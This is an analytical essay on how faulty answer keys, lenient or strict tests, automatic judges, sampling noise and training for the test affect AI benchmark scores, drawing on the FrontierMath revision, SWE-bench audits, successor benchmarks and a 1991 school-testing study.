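Few people can check a very hard problem. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days, so having several people solve each one independently would be expensive. Long solutions also have more steps where a mistake could change the final answer.

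Selecting items by models' failures adds to the problem, because a model with the right answer fails an item whose key is wrong. Suppose 5% of a pool of candidate items have wrong keys, and the builder keeps every item that a chosen model gets wrong:

| Valid items the model solves | Share of the pool kept | Wrong keys among the kept items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 10% |
| 80% | 24% | 21% |
| 95% | 10% | 51% |

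When a builder keeps only the items a model fails, a stronger model leaves fewer valid items, but all the items with wrong keys remain. If the model already solves 95% of the pool, about half the items in the new test would have wrong keys unless people checked the kept items again.

### The FrontierMath revision

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the benchmark came out in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems thoroughly, the final figure was even higher.

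According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version dates from 12 June and addresses errors in 42% of problems. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

Chance in the choice of the 2024 subsample can hardly explain the difference between 5% and 42%. Even if the second reviewers had looked at only 40 problems and found two errors, the 95% interval would extend only to about 17%. More likely, the reviewers missed many errors, or the problems Epoch AI added later were worse.

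OpenAI published scores for two models before and after the revision, in its announcement of GPT-5.5 and in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The last column is calculated with the formula above, by multiplying the corrected score by the share of problems that needed no correction or removal, which is 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4.

| Model and problems | Old version | Corrected version | Rise in points | Old score predicted from the corrected one |
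|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Tiers 1–3 | 51.7 | 85.3 | 33.6 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 36.9 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4 | 72.5 | 37.1 | 45.0 |

On Tiers 1–3, both predictions come within three points of the old scores, so the faults can account for almost all of the rise. The Tier 4 prediction is off by four or five problems, which could be chance on such a small test. Because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on the old version. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%, which was close to that limit but made it look as if the model couldn't solve about half the problems.

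Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. The formula predicts this if the faults are spread randomly across problems, because every model then loses the same proportion of its score. The differences between models still change. For example, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tiers 1–3 grew from 14.8 points to 25.7.

The faults in FrontierMath lowered GPT-5.5's score by more than 30 points, but they matter much less for the first models tested on it. In 2024 the leading models solved more than 90% of the problems in GSM8K and MATH but less than 2% of those in FrontierMath. If 42% of the FrontierMath problems were already faulty, correcting them would have raised a score of 2% to about 3.5%, so nearly all of the drop came from other causes, mainly the difficulty of the problems.

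### Software tests that reject correct code

In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, each of the 500 tasks comes from a real bug report, and a model's code must pass tests that the model can't see. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, it tried to remove faulty tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

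The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details of the implementation that the task doesn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra functions. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.
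- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those were flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of all the tasks. If no model could pass the flawed tasks, a perfect model would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

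A model can exceed such a ceiling if it has memorized what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version in which that parameter first appeared. A model would lose points like these on a successor without leaks even if it were just as good at programming, so faulty tests can increase the effect of contamination.

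SWE-Bench Pro shows the effect of lenient tests. In a later audit of its 731 public tasks, OpenAI first flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 as broken, while engineers in a separate review classed 249 as broken. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails all of them can score at most 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often blamed tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which could explain most of the score above 70%. Good guesses and leaked solutions could explain the rest.

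### Automatic judges

Many mathematics benchmarks use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of grading on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 14.6% of them. A label marks the 5.6% of the problems that don't suit this kind of grading, for example because they require a proof or depend on a picture.

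A model can lose points for a sensible response when a problem's picture is missing. For 28 of the 61 picture problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong.

Ballon and colleagues had two judges, Omni-Judge (the benchmark's original judge) and GPT-5 mini, grade five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. Changing the judge changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The judges also disagreed more on harder problems. For one model, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points below GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points below on the hardest. For two models, Omni-Judge gave higher scores than GPT-5 mini on the hardest quarter. Unlike the faults in FrontierMath, these errors did not lower every model's score by a similar proportion, so they could reverse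 the order.

Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Leaving aside 14 cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%. It usually erred by failing to recognise that two differently written answers were equal. In one case, the only difference was an unsimplified fraction.

GPT-5 mini was better but not reliable. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference. The 14 faulty cases also show that two careful readings had not found every error. Ballon and colleagues had not set out to check the reference answers, so their 14.6% is a poor estimate of how many of those are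 wrong.

### Sampling noise in small tests

Even a test with no faults gives an imprecise score if it has few items. For a model that answers a share p of n items correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50%, this gives:

| Number of items | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4) | 14.9 points | 35% to 65% |
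| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.4 points | 46% to 54% |

If a model scored about 50% on both tests, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be almost 16 points. A drop of 10 points from the larger test to the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

The formula works badly for small tests with scores near 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of 6% to 25% for a model that solves 6 of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro set a record on the old Tier 4 with a similar score, 13%, beating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that lead as not statistically significant.

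Small subsets can produce much larger differences by chance. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the held-back ones. This 30-point gap is not statistically significant. If the model had scored higher on the problems OpenAI had, many people would probably have taken a gap of the same size as proof of contamination.

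Adding items to a test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove faults in the items. If 20% of the answer keys in a 10,000-item test were wrong, a perfect model would score very close to 80% every time.

### How to check for faults

A benchmark's builder can largely rule out faulty items or grading as the cause of a score drop by publishing an audit of a random sample of items. The sample must include items that models pass, since an audit of failures alone misses lenient grading and overstates how common faults are. Reviewers should solve the items without seeing the answer key. If the benchmark uses an automatic judge, the builder can report how often the judge agrees with experts at each difficulty level. Ballon and colleagues also recommend using several judges on contested items and allowing partial credit.

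When builders correct a benchmark, the most useful figures they can report are the same models' scores before and after the correction. They should also report technical failures. Epoch AI does this for the old Tier 4, where Grok 4 scored 2% but 8 of its 48 attempts ran into connection errors, most of which would have counted as wrong answers.

If a test hasn't been audited, readers can find possible errors by looking for answers that several models share but that differ from the answer key. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained a misprint, and several models correctly solved the problem as printed, all answering 281718171540. Independent mistakes are unlikely to produce the same twelve-digit number. On a multiple-choice test, such agreement would be much weaker evidence of an error because there are only a few options to choose from.

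People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE when graded with the same answer keys as BERT, so faulty items can't explain most of the 31 points BERT missed.

Readers can also compare what fraction of its old score each model keeps. If random faults were the only cause of a drop, every model would keep about the same fraction, however many faults the old test had. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 fit this pattern, with GPT-5.5 scoring 61% as high on the faulty version as on the corrected one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62%. But from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o kept 82% of its score and Gemma-7B only 54%. Random faults alone don't explain that gap, and neither do faults concentrated in the hardest questions, which would lower the stronger model's score by a larger fraction.

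## What happened after earlier drops

People often take a large score drop to mean that models lack something developers will need years to build. Later scores on past successor benchmarks show how accurate such predictions have been.

### How long the gaps lasted

The table below covers twelve well-known pairs of tests with published scores on both. It over-represents famous benchmarks, because successors that few people adopt have hardly any later scores. Developers also work hardest on famous benchmarks, so the gaps in the table probably closed faster than is typical.

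The time runs from the successor's release until a model reached the human score or 90%. "At most" means that an earlier system may have reached that score first.

| Old test → successor | Model | Old score | First score on successor | Released | Time to human score or 90% | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 → SQuAD 2.0 | DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | June 2018 | 13 months at most | Above the human score |
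| SWAG → HellaSwag | BERT | 86 | 47.3 | May 2019 | 22 months at most | About the human score |
| GLUE → SuperGLUE | BERT | 80.2 | 69.0 | May 2019 | 19 months | Above the human score |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 88.7 | 72.6 | June 2024 | About 17 months | About 90 |
| MMLU → Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o | 88.7 | 2.7 | January 2025 | More than 12 months | 64.7 with tools |
| BIG-Bench Hard → Extra Hard | Best at the time | Over 90 | 44.8 | February 2025 | Unclear | About 74, probably on a different average |
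| AIME → USAMO 2025 proofs | o3-mini | 87 | Under 5 | March 2025 | 12 months, on the 2026 problems | About 95 |
| ARC-AGI-1 → ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 75.7 | About 4 | March 2025 | 16 months at most | 95.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 → ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.8 | March 2026 | 6 months, with an adapter | 100, with an adapter |
| SWE-bench Verified → SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5 | 74.9 | 23.3 | September 2025 | Not reached when OpenAI audited it | 80.3, with many broken tasks |
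| SWE-Bench Pro → DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 70 | May 2026 | Not reached | 79.0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 → 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | October 2026 | Not reached | 49.1 |

The size of a drop predicted little about how long the gap would last. BERT lost only 11 points on SuperGLUE, but models needed 19 months to reach the human score. GPT-5.6 lost 85 points on ARC-AGI-3, but another model had nearly solved that test two months later. The comparison is rough because the first drop came in 2019 and the second in 2026, when AI progress was much faster.

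Forecasts can also be too optimistic. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a prediction that Humanity's Last Exam could be saturated within 12 months. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best score, 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

A benchmark can also go out of use before models saturate it. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models, lists MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. The company now uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, in its main index.

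### Three ways to close a gap

A score gap can close because people learn to use the same model better, because developers build a more capable model, or because developers train models for the new test. The first is easy to check by rerunning an old model with new settings. The other two are harder to separate because a new model usually differs from the old one in both general ability and preparation for popular tests.

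SQuAD 2.0, HellaSwag and SuperGLUE come with their own training questions. The systems that first did badly had already trained on those questions, so that training can't explain much of the later improvement. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 83.1 within months of its release. In July 2019, RoBERTa reached 89.8, just above the human score of 89.5, without extra question-answering data. Most of its lead over DocQA + ELMo must therefore have come from a better model.

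Results on HellaSwag also suggest that later models were more capable. GPT-3 scored 79.3% with a few solved examples in its prompt, 32 points more than BERT, which had trained on thousands of HellaSwag questions. BERT was at a disadvantage because the dataset's builders had selected wrong answers that fooled it, but that is unlikely to explain all 32 points. Training for the task probably contributed to later gains. Unicorn, the first system known to have passed 90%, was a T5 model that its developers had trained on several common-sense datasets, including HellaSwag. On SuperGLUE, larger T5 models did much better than smaller ones with nearly the same training, which also suggests that the models themselves became more capable.

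Memorised questions probably explain little of the rise in MMLU-Pro scores from 73% to 90%, because the four base models tested for leaks recited at most 0.4% of the questions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with similar tasks affects MMLU-Pro scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from such practice.

On Phan and colleagues' exam, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools. Tools therefore raised the same model's score by about eight points. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, so the gain is unlikely to come mainly from looking up the answers.

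Most of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam came from newer models. The University of Sydney article compares developers' work on such benchmarks to cramming for an exam. Scores would also rise if models had learned more in general, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell whether that comparison is right. The exam's builders kept some questions hidden, and comparing scores on the hidden and public questions would give much better evidence.

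In the mathematics pair, the task changes from giving a single whole number on the AIME to writing complete proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A team that included MathArena's researchers had people grade models' proofs for the 2025 problems shortly after the contest, and every model in the first round scored below 5%. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored about 95% on the 2026 problems. It could not have memorised the proofs, because the problems didn't exist when it was trained. Developers had probably trained their models to write proofs, but that skill is useful far beyond one contest.

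BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a more difficult one. It combines the task scores using a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to a model's worst tasks. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. On this measure, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% and the best general-purpose model 9.8%. Google later reported about 74% for Gemma 4 31B, but apparently as an ordinary average, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far scores have recovered from the drop, or why.

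On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, which is the clearest evidence that better use of the same model can raise scores.

### The coding benchmarks

In coding, researchers moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierCode in just over a year, and each successor changed more than the difficulty.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, partly because some tasks were faulty. Some of the earlier improvement also depended on the set-up. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded the agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed.

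Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on it in September 2025, 52 points lower than on Verified. Scale AI later listed GPT-5 at about 42%, with looser limits on each run and high reasoning effort. The record has since reached 80.3%, 57 points above GPT-5's first score. About 19 of those points could therefore have come from running the same model with better settings.

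The other 38 points are harder to explain. Newer models were more capable, but developers also used their own harnesses, and the record score includes points from broken tasks. The rise to 80.3% therefore probably overstates how much models had improved at programming.

The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that top models had clustered within a narrow band on SWE-Bench Pro, but on DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points more than its nearest competitor. According to Datacurve's launch text, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, DeepSWE's prompts are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and its solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

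GPT-5.5 scored higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI had reported 58.6%. A likely reason is that roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If GPT-5.5 failed all of those, it solved about 84% of the rest, so DeepSWE may still have been harder. Scores can therefore hold steady or rise on a harder successor if enough of the old benchmark's tasks were broken.

Epoch AI notes that all current DeepSWE configurations use the same harness, which rules out harness differences, a common explanation for later gains. But in June, Datacurve changed how it ran and graded the tasks. The best score on the revised version was 79.0% in October, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, from Meta's own test of its model. The nine-point rise since May could reflect a better model, the new grading or training aimed at DeepSWE. The drops on MaxxBench are weak evidence of such training.

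Cognition's FrontierCode followed in June. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply that it scored roughly 87% on the easiest third and 55% on the middle third. The same model's headline score could therefore be 13% or 52%, depending on which tasks are counted.

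FrontierCode 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 45.5%. Thirteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort roughly matched Opus 5.5's score at an average of $6.72 per task, against $12.82 for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The article also reports that Fable scored best at extra-high effort, and that at maximum effort its score fell and the cost rose to $44.70 per task.

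Anthropic had only thirteen days to train a model on the new version, and Cognition doesn't publish the tasks. But developers had known the grading method since June and could have trained for it. Cognition also reports that 80% of the reference solutions differ from the code that the original projects adopted, so memorising the public solution would often help a model less. The 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is small for a test with 132 tasks, and it isn't strong evidence about what caused the improvement.

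### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to merge

Code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified may still not satisfy a maintainer, who also considers whether it is readable, fits the project and avoids causing problems elsewhere. METR measured how much this difference matters.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could accept it or request changes and give a reason.

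METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate was 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than their automatic scores. In METR's counts, maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests, against 68% of the human patches. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke other code.

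METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests. This helped the models, because maintainers would normally expect a programmer to supply tests. But the agents were at a disadvantage in having only one attempt, since human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The study included no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

FrontierCode tests this missing part. In one task, a model must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the code.

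FrontierCode's prompts include the project's rules for style and testing, so models have more guidance than they had in METR's study. This makes a low score harder to blame on a missing instruction. But a low score doesn't show that a high score on SWE-bench Verified was inflated, because a model can be good at writing code that passes tests but poor at writing code that maintainers want to keep.

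### Do hidden tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Private benchmarks might have been expected to last longer, because hiding the test items should prevent models from memorising them.

The evidence is thin, because only four of the study's 60 benchmarks were private. Even if hiding the items cut the share of saturated benchmarks in half, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would look no lower than the public rate. The study also measured saturation at one point in time, rather than how quickly each benchmark reached that level, so it can't show that hidden tests saturate as fast as public ones.

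The choice of benchmarks could matter too. Akhtar and colleagues mainly chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports from major developers or in widely cited papers, so developers had good reason to improve their scores on most of them, including the private ones. A little-known hidden test might stay difficult for longer simply because nobody is trying to improve on it.

Scores on a hidden test can saturate without a leak, as they did on ARC-AGI-2. In a yearly competition, teams submit systems to run on private tasks. Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The teams knew the format and could build systems for it, so hiding the tasks protects against memorisation but not against training aimed at the benchmark.

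In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant in the simple comparison. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a lower noise estimate, so the same gap between leading models counts as less saturated.

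Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The paper's examples of lasting expert-made benchmarks included BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI. But researchers had already built BIG-Bench Extra Hard because leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and the first two versions of ARC-AGI were close to saturation by late 2026. The index can classify a benchmark as unsaturated even when models score close to the maximum, as long as their scores differ enough.

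### Giving pupils the old test again

When scores on important tests rose in American schools in the 1980s, researchers faced a similar question about whether pupils had learned more or had only become better prepared for those tests. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district that had changed its test.

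The district used one commercial test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
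| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the new test replaced the old one, then recovered within three years. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower than pupils had in 1986. Much of the recovery was evidently specific to the new test, and some of the 1986 score had been specific to the old one.

Part of the original drop occurred because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. That doesn't affect the comparison between 1986 and 1990 on the old test, because the researchers used the same questions and scale both times.

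The pattern in reading was different. Scores dropped by eight months on the new test and hardly recovered, but they also fell on the old test. Preparing specifically for the new test seems to have helped little, and the benefit of preparing for the old one may have faded.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave some of them a parallel form of the current test, with different questions but the same format and content. The results were within one month of the official scores, so low effort and memorisation of particular questions were both unlikely explanations. The pupils could answer new questions of the familiar kind, but they did worse on another test of the same subject. In the terms used for models, their narrow generalization was good but their broad generalization was weaker.

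A second check used a test with similar content but different types of question. The researchers first gave it to pupils in other districts to adjust for its difficulty. After this adjustment, pupils in the study district scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's own test.

The article *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the study doesn't name the district or the tests. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't check whether something unusual happened there. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to persuade the district to take part. The 1986 and 1990 pupils were also different children. The share of minority pupils in the sample hardly changed on average, but other differences could have affected the scores. The 1990 checks with individual pupils avoid this problem, and in mathematics they support the same conclusion.

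The same method can help explain why a gap between models closes. A newer model that does better on the successor because it is more capable should usually do at least as well as its predecessor on the old kind of task. If it was mainly trained for the successor, its gain on the old kind of task should be much smaller or absent.

Researchers have done parts of this comparison with models. As with the pupils, preparing for the new test didn't fully replace preparing for the old one when BERT was trained on HellaSwag and tested on SWAG. In contrast, larger T5 models scored higher on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, but they had been trained for both, so their scores can't show what would happen after developers stopped preparing for GLUE.

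Researchers would often learn little from reusing a saturated benchmark, because the newer model has no room to improve its score and its training data may still contain the old answers. They would do better to write new items using the old procedure, as researchers did for GSM1k, and test both models on them with the same settings.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models can reliably do tasks that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising. They didn't compare models before and after training for a successor benchmark, so the results show a present weakness but don't show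 that models lost older skills.

FrontierCode would suit a full retest because newer models still have plenty of room to improve on version 1.1 and the tasks aren't public. If models gain 20 points on version 2.0 over the next year but almost nothing on version 1.1, a likely explanation will be that they were trained for the new version.

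## How far a drop should change beliefs about general capability

Researchers seldom run a retest of that kind, so readers usually have to decide from the published scores how far to trust the old one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

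### Two drops from the same starting point

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that contamination, adaptive overfitting or narrow training for the test inflated a model's old score. The model then scores lower on a new test. The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses.

| New test | Chance of a drop if inflated | Chance of a drop if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a drop | Belief after no drop |
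|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor chosen because models fail it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| Matched replication | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 86% | 12% |

For the replication, the calculation is:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.21 / 0.245 = 86%

Almost every model loses points on a test chosen for its difficulty, so the drop hardly changes the reader's belief about general capability. A model keeping its score would be more informative. On the replication, a score that isn't inflated should stay mostly the same, so a drop is strong evidence of inflation. The figure of 0.70 allows for inflation that a replication would miss, such as from training on close imitations of the test.

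The 0.05 is the weakest of these guesses. ImageNetV2 was carefully matched to ImageNet and still turned out harder. If hidden differences in difficulty caused a drop for 20% of honest scores, the belief would rise only to 60%, or to 38% if they did so for half.

A second replication with the same likelihood ratio would raise the belief from 86% to 99%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the same team wrote both sets of items and made both slightly too hard, the second drop would add little evidence.

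### What several models add

If models keep the same ranking on the harder test, that is evidence against the possibility that only a few of them had inflated scores. All the scores could still be inflated, and the gaps between models could still be wrong. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI services were getting cheaper at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination kept the models' ranking almost identical (0.998), but it moved the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, which is large relative to the main estimate, a fall of 0.73.

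Comparing models with equal scores on the old benchmark can make even a hard successor informative. Suppose that models with uninflated scores of 85% lose 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and that models with inflated scores of 85% lose 30 points on average, with the same spread. If we start with a 30% probability that a model's score is inflated, a 30-point loss raises that probability to 91%. A 24-point loss lowers it to 19%, because 24 is closer to the average loss for uninflated scores.

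The result depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation is 8 in both groups, a 30-point loss raises the belief to only 48%. The spread could easily be that wide on a harder test, because models with the same score on the old test may differ in abilities it didn't measure.

Anchor items, which appear in both tests, help identify the cause of a score drop. If a model's score on them changes from one test to the other, the set-up or grading has probably changed. If it stays the same, the drop must come from the new items. Anchor items can also reveal memorisation. Suppose several models score 10 points lower on the new items than on the anchor items, but another scores 25 points lower. That model may have memorised the anchor items, which have been public for longer. But if every model had memorised them, the new items would look harder than they are.

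People's scores on the old and new benchmarks are a useful control because most people haven't trained for either. If the same group of people does equally well on both while models do worse on the new one, faulty answer keys probably didn't cause the drop. But the models' old scores may still not have been inflated, as with ImageNetV2, where models were apparently just more sensitive than people to small changes in the images.

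| Observation | Explanation it favours | What else could fit |
|---|---|---|
| All models lose about the same amount in log-odds and keep their order | Harder items | Equal inflation of all the old scores |
| Models with equal old scores lose very different amounts on matched items | Contamination or narrow training in those that lose most | Chance, if the tests are small |
| Models with equal old scores lose very different amounts on harder items | Differences in ability that the old test hid | Contamination or narrow training |
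| Models that the builders used to select items lose more than equally good models | Selection by those models' mistakes | A real weakness that those models share |
| A model's score on anchor items differs between the tests | A change in set-up or grading | Random variation between runs |
| People keep their scores while models lose points | Memorisation, or a weakness that people don't have | A more expert group of people on the new test |
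| People lose points too | Harder or faulty items | A less careful group of people on the new test |
| A score recovers when only the harness or prompt changes | Poor elicitation | Hints about the test in the new set-up |
| A score recovers when only the answer keys or grading change | Errors in the test | Grading that is now too lenient |

### One dimension in many benchmarks

Even strong evidence that a score was inflated applies only to that score, while researchers estimate general capability from many benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The medians for pairs in the same category and pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, differed by only 0.11.

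Correlations between benchmark scores are higher when the models being compared were released years apart, because a model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on nearly any test. The correlations are probably weaker among models released in the same month.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive, so models that score high on it tend to do well on all the benchmarks.

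The second component, the Claude profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics, was only slightly larger than random data would produce. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were small enough to be noise. The analysis filled in many missing scores from similar models, so the exact shares of variance are uncertain.

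If a model does badly on one successor benchmark but well on most other tests, the poor result is more likely to reflect noise or something specific to that benchmark than low general capability. Consistently poor results on several new tests of different kinds would be much stronger evidence of low general capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. In the formula, a model's capability replaces ability, and a benchmark's slope replaces discrimination.

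The benchmarks don't need to share any items, because models tested on several of them connect their scores. If the same models score about 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second gets a higher difficulty. A model tested only on the second can then be compared with models tested only on the first. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

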